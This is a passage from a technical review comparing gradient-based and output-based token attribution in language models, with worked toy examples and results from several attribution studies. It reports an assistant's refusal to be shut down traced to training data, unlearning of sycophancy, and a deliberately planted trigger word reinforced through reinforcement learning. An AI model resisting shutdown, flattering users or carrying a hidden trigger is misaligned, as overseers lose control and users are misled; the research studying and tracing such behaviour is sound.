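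The metric resembles target-token influence, but it uses the text's own gradient in place of the query and omits the curvature correction. It therefore measures a token's share of the update's size and direction, which may have little to do with a particular behaviour. Computing each token's gradient separately would take one backward pass per token. The finite-difference method would take much less compute, with one backward pass for the total gradient and one forward pass at each of two nearby settings of the weights.

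Ling and colleagues averaged the scores by position and found a sharp peak at the first few tokens of the sycophantic answers, which often began with stock phrases such as "You are absolutely right!". They suspected that the models were mainly unlearning these openings and keeping the underlying tendency to agree. They therefore reduced the weight of the first token to 0.05 and of the next 14 to 0.1, and left the rest at 1.

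This tests the explanation indirectly, and the new weights mostly had a small effect on sycophancy. On questions about language technology, Llama-3-8B originally matched the user's opinion 98.6 per cent of the time. Unlearning with equal weights reduced this to 50.9 per cent, and the new weights reduced it to 50.4. The largest improvement was for Qwen2.5-7B on philosophy questions, from 87.9 to 83.7 per cent, but its result on political questions became slightly worse. The opening tokens may have dominated the gradient, but most of Llama's reduction in sycophancy occurred even with equal weights.

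## When the two influences agree and when they differ

The training gradient for the rows of the input embedding table consists of the same derivatives that saliency methods compute. This match depends on several conditions and does not hold for the model's other weights. A token can therefore change a prediction but contribute little to the weight update, or alter the update without changing the prediction.

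### The embedding row

Suppose that a model uses one table to turn tokens into embeddings and a separate one to turn final vectors into logits. The row $E_w$ for word $w$ can then affect the loss only at positions where the word occurs, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_w}=\sum_{i:\,x_i=w}\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}$$

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh et al., 2022) uses this identity to split a training example's influence among its words. Each term on the identity's right-hand side is the vector a saliency method would compute at position $i$ if the output quantity were the loss.

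The two match exactly when the word occurs once and the loss covers a single prediction. If a model trains on "Water is composed of hydrogen" with a loss only on "hydrogen", the gradient for the embedding row of "Water" is the saliency vector for the log-probability of "hydrogen", with its sign reversed. The length of that gradient is the gradient-norm score of "Water".

In this case saliency also predicts how much the update helps. A gradient step on that row alone raises the log-probability of "hydrogen" by about the learning rate times the squared length of the saliency vector. If the length is 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the gain is about 0.009.

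If the word occurs twice, the gradient of its embedding row is the sum of the two occurrences' saliency vectors. If these are (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0), each occurrence has a saliency score of 0.3, but the row's gradient is zero.

### What breaks the match

Ordinary training computes a loss for every prediction, so in the seven-token water sentence, the embedding row for "Water" receives saliency vectors from all six predictions, and these can cancel. A heatmap for "hydrogen" might highlight "Water" even though the opposing contributions from "hydrogen" and "oxygen" leave its row almost unchanged. Saliency also matches the training gradient only when the score is a log-probability, because the gradient of a logit score lacks the factor $1-p$.

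Most of the gradient belongs to weights other than the token's own row. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the input and output tables together make up 73.4 per cent of the weights in Pythia-70M but only 9.2 per cent in Pythia-2.8B. "Water" influences the gradient for the attention and feedforward layers and also for the rows of other words, since "composed" may have a different saliency vector after "Air".

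Many models use the same table for input and output, an arrangement called weight tying. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models that do this, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 among those that keep the tables separate. With tying, the gradient of a row has a second part:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_w}=\sum_{i:\,x_i=w}\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}+\sum_t\big(p_t(w)-\mathbf 1[x_{t+1}=w]\big)\,z_t$$

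Here $p_t(w)$ is the probability the model gives to $w$ at position $t$, and $z_t$ is the final vector there. Press and Wolf derived the corresponding update for recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016). They pointed out that every row changes at every step, including the rows for words not in the text. The water sentence would change the row for "helium" because the model gives that word some probability of coming next.

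The second part can be larger than the first. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo model with a tied table, about 70 per cent of the table's gradient norm during the first 1,000 steps came from its output role, not from saliency vectors. They measured only one training run.

The optimiser can also change the relative sizes of the updates. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. On the first step, entries of 0.3 and 0.003 therefore produce almost the same change. Later steps also include momentum from earlier texts, so a row can move even when its word is absent from the current batch.

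### TracIn-WE

The method that Yeh and colleagues built on the identity is called TracIn-WE. It adapts TracIn, a 2020 method that takes the inner product of a training example's gradient and a test example's gradient and adds up the results from several checkpoints. TracIn-WE uses only the word embeddings. The row for a word has a gradient of zero in any example that lacks the word, so only shared words contribute:

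$$\text{score}(x,x')=\sum_{w\in x\cap x'}\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial E_w}\cdot\frac{\partial L(x')}{\partial E_w}$$

With this choice of sign, a positive score means that training on $x$ reduces the loss on $x'$. Each shared word has its own term, so the score can be explained word by word.

One of their examples shows how a word's saliency can differ from its influence on a particular query. They wrote four pairs of sentences, each containing "not" once, for a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The saliency vector for "not" had a similar length in all four pairs. Its term in the influence score between two pairs was 0.34 when both used "not" the same way ("I do not like him" and "I do not like to read"). The term was −0.12 when the second pair had the opposite correct answer, and −0.05 when "not" appeared in "not only". Saliency scores based on length would be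 similar for all these uses because they discard the vector's direction.

In another example, a training comment labelled as non-toxic contained both "lazy" and "end". "Lazy" accounted for −7.6 of the training comment's total influence of −9.2 on one toxic test comment. For a second test comment, which also contained both words, "end" had the largest term, at −3.12.

To test the method, Yeh and colleagues removed the training examples that most supported a prediction and retrained the model. On a dataset of toxic comments, the score of the correct class fell by an average of 0.100 with TracIn-WE, compared with 0.013 when TracIn used the last layer. It fell by 0.067 with a simpler method that combined word overlap with the error in the output, so shared vocabulary may explain much of the advantage on that dataset. On the sentence-pair task, however, the score fell by 0.198 with TracIn-WE,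 using only each example's ten most salient positions, and by 0.004 with the word-overlap method. These experiments removed whole examples, so they do not test how well TracIn-WE divides influence among words.

TracIn-WE's reliance on shared words is a clear weakness. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* found that "service" in a training text was related to "services" and "serving" in a query, but TracIn-WE would give those pairs no score because each token has its own row. The problem may grow with model size. When Grosse and colleagues traced an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down to training texts, the top 20 texts for an 810-million-parameter model all shared short sequences of tokens with the query. The top texts for a 52-billion-parameter model had little overlap with the query and were related to it by theme.

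Yeh and colleagues argue that the start and end markers in every input partly solve this problem, because their gradients depend on the meaning of the whole example. They tested this on the 5,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with each test comment. Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the score of the correct class by 0.018, compared with 0.006 for last-layer TracIn. Without the markers and other common tokens, the method failed. These tests used bidirectional models. In a left-to-right model, an end marker with nothing after it has no saliency, so only the start marker could help.

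In that experiment, the embedding table also stayed fixed during training, but the gradients for its rows still helped identify influential examples. TracIn-WE can therefore indicate changes elsewhere in the model even when the embeddings themselves don't change.

Other layers may be better indicators. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) added errors to training data, removed the 30 per cent of examples with the lowest influence scores and retrained four models. For RoBERTa-Large, TracIn worked best on the embedding layer. In the larger models, early and middle attention layers were generally better, though for Llama-3.2 1B no method beat removing examples at random. Yeh and colleagues favoured the embedding layer because gradients from different examples cancel less there, but Vitel and Chhabra found little or no correlation between cancellation and accuracy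 after retraining.

### A toy model with two tokens

The two influences can differ even in a model with two weights. Suppose that each token is a vector, that the model adds the vectors to get $h$, and that it gives the correct answer the probability $p=\sigma(w\cdot h)$, where $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The weights are $w=(2,0)$, and the tokens are $A=(1,0)$ and $B=(0,1)$. Training changes only $w$, and the gradient of the loss $-\log p$ with respect to $w$ is $-(1-p)\,h$.

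| Text | $h$ | $p$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, 1) | 0.881 | (−0.119, −0.119) |
| A only | (1, 0) | 0.881 | (−0.119, 0) |
| B only | (0, 1) | 0.500 | (0, −0.500) |

Removing B does not change the prediction, so B has no influence on the output. But B determines whether training changes the second weight. Training on the full text teaches the model to associate B with the answer, even though B did not help produce that answer.

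Removing A lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.5, so all of the influence on the output comes from A. Because A already makes the answer likely, it also reduces the size of the gradient for B's weight from 0.5 to 0.119, and the model learns less about B. Inoculation prompts, which are instructions in training texts that already call for an unwanted trait, may work in a similar way on a larger scale.

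The difference shows after one training step with a learning rate of 1. Training on the full text changes the weights to (2.119, 0.119) and raises the probability of the correct answer given B alone from 0.5 to 0.530. Training on B without A raises it to 0.622, and training on A without B leaves it at 0.5.

Ranking tokens by the length of their gradient influence would not show this. Subtracting the gradient with the token absent from the gradient with it present gives (−0.119, 0.381) for A and (0, −0.119) for B. The lengths are 0.40 and 0.12, so A ranks first on gradient influence as well as on output influence. But for a query that contains only B, the score from the background section is $-0.190\,\eta$ for A and $+0.060\,\eta$ for B, which means A works against that query and B supports it.

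The two tokens' separate influences on the gradient also do not sum to their joint influence. Removing both tokens leaves $h$ at zero, so the gradient is zero too, and the joint influence is (−0.119, −0.119). The separate influences sum to (−0.119, 0.262), which has the opposite sign for the second weight.

### Two terms in gradient influence

To obtain the input-token influence that Grosse and colleagues defined, multiply A by a number $c$, so that $h=cA+B$, and differentiate the gradient $g=-(1-p)\,h$ at $c=1$. By the product rule,

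$$\frac{dg}{dc}=-(1-p)\,A+p(1-p)\,(w\cdot A)\,h$$

The first term is the token's own direction in the update, which is there because the token is part of the vector that multiplies the error. The second term is the token's effect on the error. If A makes the correct answer more likely, it reduces the error and therefore the learning from everything in $h$, including A itself.

The factor $w\cdot A$ in the second term is A's output influence on the logit, as measured by gradient times input. Gradient influence therefore depends partly on output influence. B's output influence is zero, which leaves only the first term, (0, −0.119). For A, output influence is 2, and the two terms are (−0.119, 0) and (0.210, 0.210), which add up to (0.091, 0.210).

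Removing A completely gives a different result. If $p_0$ is the probability without A, presence minus absence is

$$-(1-p)\,A+(p-p_0)\,B=(-0.119,\;0.381)$$

The first term is the same as before, but the second now applies only to B, because the model can't learn about A when A is absent. The two definitions therefore give opposite signs for the first weight. For a query containing only A, A would count as harmful under rescaling but helpful under presence minus absence.

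The disagreement arises because the gradient moves away from zero and then partly back as A grows. For the first weight it is 0 at $c=0$, about −0.139 at $c=0.64$ and −0.119 at $c=1$. Strengthening A initially gives the model more to learn about A, but eventually makes its prediction so confident that the gradient shrinks. Rescaling measures the slope at $c=1$, where the gradient is moving back towards zero, while presence minus absence compares the gradients at $c=1$ and $c=0$. Averaging the slope over the whole path, as integrated gradients does for outputs, would recover this difference exactly.

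Presence minus absence is the relevant definition of influence for deciding whether to delete a token from training data. Rescaling takes less compute for a whole text, but it can give the wrong sign for the effect of deletion, even in a model this small.

The same two terms appear in every linear layer of a transformer. Since a layer's gradient is the sum of the products $b_i s_i^\top$ of backward signals and inputs, rescaling a token by $c$ changes it at the rate

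$$\sum_i\left(b_i\,\frac{\partial s_i^\top}{\partial c}+\frac{\partial b_i}{\partial c}\,s_i^\top\right)$$

The first part comes from the token's information in the layer's inputs. The second part includes the token's effect on the errors and on how attention and the other layers propagate those errors back.

A different loss can remove the effect on the error. In the toy model, the negative log-odds loss $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ equals $-w\cdot h$, so its gradient with respect to $w$ is $-h$. A and B then contribute (−1, 0) and (0, −1) to the gradient, whatever the model predicts.

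Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used this loss to search for the source of invented facts they had taught Qwen3.5-4B. In one test with 50 relevant documents per fact, a plain inner product of gradients found 1 per cent of these documents with cross-entropy and 35 per cent with log-odds. Combining log-odds with only the ten highest token scores in each document raised this to 100 per cent. A trained model already predicts the facts it has learned, so cross-entropy now gives them a small gradient even if they produced large updates earlier. The log-odds score is better at finding those texts, but it does not describe the update another cross-entropy step would make.

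### Measurements on the same tokens

No study seems to have ranked the same tokens by both gradient influence and a direct measure of output influence, such as ablation. *Pair the Dots* connected saliency and gradient influence across different texts, but did not compare them for the words in one text. For the test sentence "i loved it!", it identified "loved" as the salient word and traced that saliency mostly to positive training examples containing "love" or "loved".

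The closest comparison uses attention weights, which are only a rough guide to output influence. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, introduced BRIDGE, a method that decides which prompt tokens to keep and which response tokens to train on. To check its scores, they replaced one prompt token at a time and measured the change in the gradient of each response token's loss. They then measured how far that change pointed along a chosen direction $v$, based mainly on the loss on held-out problems:

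$$\beta_{ij}=v^\top\big[g_j(P)-g_j(P_{i\to\text{replaced}})\big]$$

Here $g_j(P)$ is the gradient from response token $j$ given the prompt $P$. The gradient influence of prompt token $i$ is the sum of the values over all the selected response tokens.

On 200 maths problems with Llama-3.2-3B, the rank correlation between attention and this measure was −0.05. Multiplying the attention from each response token by $v^\top g_j(P)$, the value of training on that token, raised the correlation to 0.91. Of the tokens in the top 75 per cent by attention alone, 71 per cent were in the correct top 75 per cent, slightly below the 75 per cent expected by chance.

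Part of the gap may arise because attention weights are never negative, while gradient influence can be. If training on a response token works against the chosen goal, a prompt token that strongly supports that response token would have high attention and a negative gradient influence. The result covers only one model, one kind of task and gradients from the last four layers. It also assumes plain gradient descent, although the final training used AdamW.

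The same study confirms that token influences interact. The effects of replacing two prompt tokens together had a rank correlation of 0.80, across response tokens, with the sum of the two separate effects. With 32 tokens, the correlation fell to 0.48. Separate token scores can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of deleting a whole passage.

Gradient influence can also change quickly during training. BRIDGE scored the same prompt tokens before and after training briefly on about 5 per cent of the data, and the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.17. The direction $v$ also changed between the two measurements, so this figure does not isolate the change in the tokens' own gradients.

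### Cases

A token with high output influence usually has some gradient influence too if the output is the log-probability of the word that appears in the text. If removing a token lowers that word's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the target entry of the error signal grows in magnitude from 0.1 to 0.7, and the gradient normally changes too.

When output influence is measured with a logit score, a token can have high output influence and almost no gradient influence. If "France" increases the log-odds of "Paris" from 6 to 10, the probability rises only from 0.9975 to 0.99995. The error is tiny with or without "France", so the model learns little from the prediction.

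The opposite case is common when a model learns something new. Suppose "Velmar" is an invented name and a training text says that Velmar was born in Utrecht. Before training on this text, the name does not make "Utrecht" any more likely, but the update can connect the two.

The table gives plausible examples rather than measurements. The first four rows cover only the loss on the predicted word, and the last two cover the loss on the token itself.

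| Output influence | Gradient influence | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | "Water", when the model predicts "hydrogen" in "Water is composed of hydrogen" | "Water" makes "hydrogen" more likely, but enough error remains to strengthen the connection |
| High | High, but reduces learning from the prediction | The first "Utrecht", when the model predicts the second in "Velmar was born in Utrecht and died in Utrecht" | The model can copy the first mention, so the second produces a smaller error |
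| High for the logit | Low | "France", when the model predicts "Paris" in "The capital of France, home of the Eiffel Tower, is Paris" | The other clues already make the model almost certain |
| Low | High | "Velmar", when the model predicts "Utrecht" in "Velmar was born in Utrecht" | The name does not yet affect the prediction, but the update connects it with the city |
| None | High | "Utrecht" at the end of the same text | No prediction follows it, but it is an unexpected target |
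| None | Low | A full stop added after "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" | No prediction follows it, and the model already expects it |

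## What tracing answers to training text shows

Researchers have used training gradients to trace misleading cues, facts, grammatical rules and planted behaviours back to the training text that the model learned them from. Some of these searches reveal patterns that analysing the prompt could not show, while others miss a source that a simple word search finds.

### Highlighting words in training examples

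An output-influence score can only highlight words in the input it explains. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, wanted to find misleading patterns in training data, such as exclamation marks that a classifier treats as a sign of toxicity. Their approach, *training-feature attribution*, finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction and then highlights words inside those examples. One version differentiates the influence score itself:

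$$\nabla_x\,\mathcal I(x,q)$$

Here $x$ stands for the embeddings of the training example and $q$ for the test prediction. The influence score contains the training gradient, so its derivative with respect to $x$ is a mixed derivative of the same kind as input-token influence. If a classifier wrongly labels a friendly post as toxic, the method might highlight the "!" in a training post that reads "shut up!".

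The researchers fine-tuned BERT classifiers and checked whether training-feature attribution found known patterns. Some film reviews on IMDb contain a rating such as 8/10, and replacing it with the opposite extreme flipped 38 per cent of the classifier's predictions. In 100 test reviews with ratings, integrated gradients placed a number from 1 to 10 among the top five words 78 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for training-feature attribution.

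Another test used a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another and relies too much on shared words. Highlighting words in the test pairs could not reveal this problem, because every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. Training pairs contain both shared and unshared words, so highlights there can be more informative. The derivative above ranked a shared word highest in 37.9 per cent of cases, only slightly more than the 32.0 per cent achieved by weighting every word in the influential examples equally. Choosing training examples by similarity instead of gradients raised the rate to 71.6 per cent, so most of the improvement on this task did not come from the training gradient.

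The method also found patterns that nobody had reported. For misclassified tweets, output attribution mostly returned punctuation and common words such as "you" and "the", and training-feature attribution added "white", "trash" and "!". Masking "white" flipped 33.3 per cent of the predictions for tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8 per cent for a random word. In a user study, nine graduate students looked for patterns that the researchers had inserted into training reviews. They identified 47.0 per cent of the patterns with training-feature attribution, 31.6 per cent with integrated gradients and 3.7 per cent when they saw only the influential reviews without highlights.

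In principle the method can expose a pattern that is missing from the test input, but these experiments hardly test that, because all the IMDb test reviews contained a rating and all the sentence pairs had overlapping words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also confirmed their findings by changing test inputs, which measures influence on the output. They did not retrain the model on tweets with "white" or "!" removed. They computed gradients only for the classifier's last layer, and the method needs a set of test examples on which the misleading pattern causes mistakes.

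### Reversing the order of a fact

The word order of a sentence determines which words are context and which are targets. Grosse and colleagues noticed that the passages most helpful to their models in completing "The first President of the United States was" consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they wrote short training texts about invented subjects and calculated each text's influence on a query. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the answer "Zorald Pfaff". The answer to the other was the composition of a substance called gleem.

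Rewording the Astrobia sentence made little difference to its influence as long as the name "Zorald Pfaff" came last, and deleting the name reduced the influence almost to zero. The reversed sentence, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", states the same fact but had much less influence. Deleting the presidency from the reversed sentence did not change its influence, which suggests that the text only made the string "Zorald Pfaff" more likely in general.

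This result follows from how a training step works. The update from each position mainly affects new inputs that resemble the layer's input there, so it helps the query most when that position has both an input like the query's and an error signal for the query's answer. In the original sentence, the position of "was" has both. In the reversed sentence, the model has to predict the name before it has read anything about Astrobia. The position of "Astrobia" has an input like the query's, but the target there is the full stop.

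Grosse and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of layers. The lower layers represent words the model has read, while the upper layers predict the next words. Training on the reversed sentence changes how the lower layers represent "Zorald Pfaff", which does not directly help the upper layers produce the name.

Output influence has no such restriction. If the reversed sentence came before the question in a prompt, attention could carry the name to the answer, because both the name and the office precede the prediction. The same sentence can therefore supply an answer from the prompt even if training on it teaches the model that answer poorly.

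The effect also appeared in translation. For a query that asked the 52-billion-parameter model to translate English into Mandarin, one influential text, with an influence of 0.116, contained English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation. Swapping the order of the languages lowered the influence to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin sentences alone. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping reduced influence at least tenfold for the top texts, but in this example the reduction is about fourfold.

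They did not train the model on any of these texts, and they acknowledge that a full training run might lead the model to generalise across word orders in ways that influence functions do not capture.

### Tracing invented facts with CATT

Searches of real training data are hard to check because nobody has a complete list of the texts from which a model learned a particular fact. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by building their benchmark, CATT (Controlled Attribution Benchmark), around invented facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about fictitious functions and rules, then tested whether attribution methods could trace the model's answers to those documents.

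In the main task, each fact is a function that always returns the same value. The function and value names are new tokens, so the model cannot have learned anything about them in pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 50 documents about each function, in styles such as tutorials and cheat sheets. The queries have the form "The output of f7(67) is", a phrase that never occurs in those documents. A harder version adds distractors, single lines that copy the wording of the queries, and even their answers, but name a different function.

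Yu and colleagues measured recall. If 50 documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that appear among the 50 highest-ranked documents. Without distractors, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 with one document per fact to 0.45 with 50, and the recall of TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, fell from 0.88 to 0.07. With distractors, every gradient method had an average recall below 0.2.

One cause is the factor $1-p$, which shrinks the gradients of documents that the model has already learned. This factor averaged below 0.01 for documents that stated a fact and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors. This difference in confidence alone gave the distractors about 20 times as much weight.

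Yu and colleagues removed this factor with the negative log-odds loss. Written in terms of the logits, with $y$ as the correct token, it is

$$-\log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}=-u_y+\log\sum_{w\ne y}\exp(u_w)$$

When log-odds replace cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the correct token's logit is always −1, and for any other token $w$ it is $p(w)/(1-p(y))$. In the four-word example where "all" is correct, the error signal is −0.56, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 with cross-entropy, and −1, 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14 with log-odds. The two vectors point in the same direction, but the second does not shrink as the model becomes more confident in the correct token. Both signals pass back through the same network, so each token's weight gradient also keeps its direction and changes only in size. The gradient for a whole document can change direction, because tokens with high probabilities now count for more.

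Yu and colleagues call the other cause dilution. A document of about 240 tokens may state the function's value in only a few places, and averaging the position scores over the whole document hides the scores at those places. They therefore averaged only the ten highest scores.

The two changes worked best together. In a test with distractors, they raised the recall of plain inner products from 0.01 to 1.00, while neither change alone raised it above 0.35. Across six methods, using both improved recall by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points over all the tasks and settings.

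The highlighted words also made more sense with log-odds than with cross-entropy. In the version without distractors, the tokens for the functions' values made up 5 to 11 times their usual share of the ten highest-scoring positions with log-odds, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 times with cross-entropy.

A second task was much harder. The model learned arbitrary rules for sorting objects, such as sending a suitcase with a red strap to the Birch queue. The queries described the objects with new nouns and new combinations of properties. Even with both changes, EK-FAC, the best gradient method, had an average recall of only 0.55.

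BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Its recall was 1.00 on both tasks and 0.96 with distractors added. Every document about a function contains the function's unique name, so a word search finds it easily. But BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same documents even if the model had never trained on them. CATT shows that better scoring can recover a known source from gradients, but it doesn't show that gradients work better than word search for this purpose.

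The models also trained on the same documents between 4 and 200 times, which probably makes the problem with $1-p$ worse than it would be for a text that appears once in pretraining. Fine-tuning lowered the models' general knowledge. One model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 49.5 to 31.5 per cent after it learned the functions.

### Influential texts that do not state the answer

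Recall counts a document as correct if it states the fact, but the documents that state a fact may not be the ones that influence the model most. Yu and colleagues tested this on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark that lists which training examples state each of thousands of facts. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on about 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts it had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model from its pretrained weights. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy on the 50 facts fell. TRAK, EK-FAC and plain inner products score each example using all its tokens.

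| Method for choosing the removed examples | With the factor $1-p$ | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 |
| Plain inner products | 7 | 22 |
| BM25 | 15 | – |
| Every example listed as stating one of the facts | 9 | – |

Removing every listed example did less damage than removing the examples that any of the gradient methods chose with log-odds. Those methods seem to find examples that teach the usual answers to a type of question. Removing these examples also lowered accuracy by 8 to 15 points on other facts of the same type, such as other people's places of birth, but hardly affected accuracy on unrelated facts. Keeping only the ten highest token scores changed the results by at most six points, so dilution mattered much less here than in CATT.

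In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in pretraining. They trained one GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported a set of facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. For the facts that only the first model learned, they ranked training sentences with K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC. Of the top ten sentences for each fact, 66 per cent mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19 per cent mentioned both.

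This is partly plausible, because sentences that mention only Paris are far more common than sentences that also mention France, and they could make "Paris" a more likely answer in general. But 22 per cent of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing each score by the length of the gradient, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text. The experiment cannot show which kind of sentence the model learned the facts from, because the researchers also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common.

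Retraining experiments on grammar give clearer evidence that a text can matter without containing the pattern in the query. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on Wikipedia and tested 15 grammatical patterns, such as the choice between "themselves" and "herself" after "most adults who left Victoria noticed". For each pattern, they used EK-FAC to find the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5 per cent of the training data. They then removed those sentences and retrained the model from scratch.

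Removing the evidence for a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This was true for every pattern and all five models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences that BM25 selected also lowered accuracy less than removing the evidence did. The effect was specific to the pattern, since removing the evidence for one pattern lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

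Output attribution could show that a model relies on "adults" to choose "themselves", but not which training sentences caused this reliance. The experiments by Dai and colleagues show that gradients can identify such sentences, even ones that lack the pattern itself. Because the experiments removed whole sentences, they do not show which words in those sentences mattered.

### Answer format and the content of a question

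The content of a question determines its correct answer, so it should strongly influence the output of a model that answers well. It may have a much weaker effect on the gradient's direction. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) separated content from answer format by rewriting the same questions in different formats.

The researchers took five sets of questions, covering trivia, reading comprehension, arithmetic, science and computer code, and put each set into seven formats. Two formats asked for a true-or-false or yes-or-no answer, four asked for one of four labelled options, and one asked for an answer in JSON, a structured data format. The researchers used 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets. For each example, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone, leaving out the embedding and unembedding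 tables. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over all pairs of examples from the two.

Individual gradients are noisy, which lowers these averages. To correct for this, Kim and colleagues divided the average similarity between two datasets by the typical similarity within them:

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

Here $\hat c(A,B)$ is the average similarity between datasets $A$ and $B$, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average similarities within each. If the similarity is 0.08 between the datasets, 0.25 within one and 0.16 within the other, the corrected value is $0.08/0.2=0.4$.

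Datasets with different questions but the same class of answer format had a corrected gradient similarity of about 0.4, while datasets with the same questions but different classes of format had a similarity of about zero. A multiple-choice question about arithmetic therefore produced a gradient more like that of a multiple-choice question about science than that of a true-or-false question about arithmetic. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and in checkpoints from early pretraining onwards.

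The answer tokens still have some effect when the embedding tables are left out, because the backward signal for the other layers starts from those tokens' unembedding rows. But shared tokens cannot explain the whole result, because similarity was also high between formats that use different labels, such as A to D and 1 to 4.

The zero for shared questions is good evidence against a general "trivia" or "arithmetic" direction in these gradients, but it does not show that a gradient contains no information about its own question. The averages mostly compare different questions from the same set, and two trivia questions about unrelated facts may have little content in common.

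Kim and colleagues also examined data chosen by LESS, a method that selects training examples whose gradients resemble those of a target task. From a pool of about 270,000 examples, LESS had chosen 5 per cent for each of three benchmarks. In the selection for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the full pool. Answers with written reasoning were 2.4 times as common in the selection for BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for TydiQA, whose answers are short.

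These ratios can make the effect look larger than it is. Single-letter answers made up 0.9 per cent of the pool, so they were still only about 3 per cent of the examples chosen for MMLU. Kim and colleagues did not retrain any models, and they point out that examples in the right format often do improve benchmark scores. They object to the claim that LESS works by finding examples that need the same skills.

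### A planted word in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model may pick up an unwanted habit from a few rewarded answers among thousands. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether gradients could find those answers. Nautiyal introduced a set of tests called BehaviorTrace and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to write the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz".

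Ten supervised examples established the habit, and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO then strengthened it. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, here four, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. During the first 200 steps, about half of the answers were eligible for a bonus if they contained QZXBT.

The bonus strengthened the habit. In an earlier experiment with nearly the same design, Nautiyal retrained the model without the answers that had received the bonus. The share of test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of randomly chosen answers had no effect.

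The first search used one gradient for each training step. Several established methods found answers that had received the bonus about four to five times as often as expected by chance. But ranking the steps by gradient length alone, ignoring QZXBT, did about as well, and beat the best of the other methods in two of the three runs. In GRPO, a group whose answers all receive the same reward produces no gradient. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps that contained it tended to have larger gradients. The methods had mainly identified the steps in which the model learned anything at all. A single gradient per step also could not separate the answers within that step.

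Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each whole answer. The training logs did not contain the original text, so the model generated new answers. After adjusting for the probability the model assigned to each answer, Nautiyal measured how often a score ranked an answer with QZXBT above one without it from the same group, where chance is 0.5.

| Run | Direction of the whole-answer gradient | Length of the whole-answer gradient | Similarity for the QZXBT token alone |
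|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

Neither measure of the whole-answer gradient worked in every run. When Nautiyal had the second model write another set of answers, its result for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer clearly better than chance.

The last column shows the cosine similarity between the gradient for producing QZXBT and a target gradient from answers where the word occurs naturally. It was positive in all three runs. When the target instead placed QZXBT at the start of an answer, where the model did not normally write it, the similarity was −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. The gradient for the same token therefore depends strongly on its context.

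The positive values do not show that token gradients can identify which answers strengthened the habit, and a text search for QZXBT would find nearly all of those answers anyway. Both gradients in that comparison come from producing the same word in similar contexts, so some similarity is expected. The model also uses one table for input and output embeddings, so part of the similarity may come from that word's row. Nautiyal describes the result as a lead and leaves open whether it would hold for a behaviour such as sycophancy, which is spread across a whole answer.

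### Separating the gradient, the averaging and the estimator

A search can fail because the gradient lacks the relevant information, because averaging hides it, or because the estimator (the formula that compares the gradient with the query) gives it too little weight. CATT helps separate these causes because Yu and colleagues changed the loss, the averaging and the estimator independently. The table gives recall averaged over different numbers of documents per fact.

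| Task | Estimator | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
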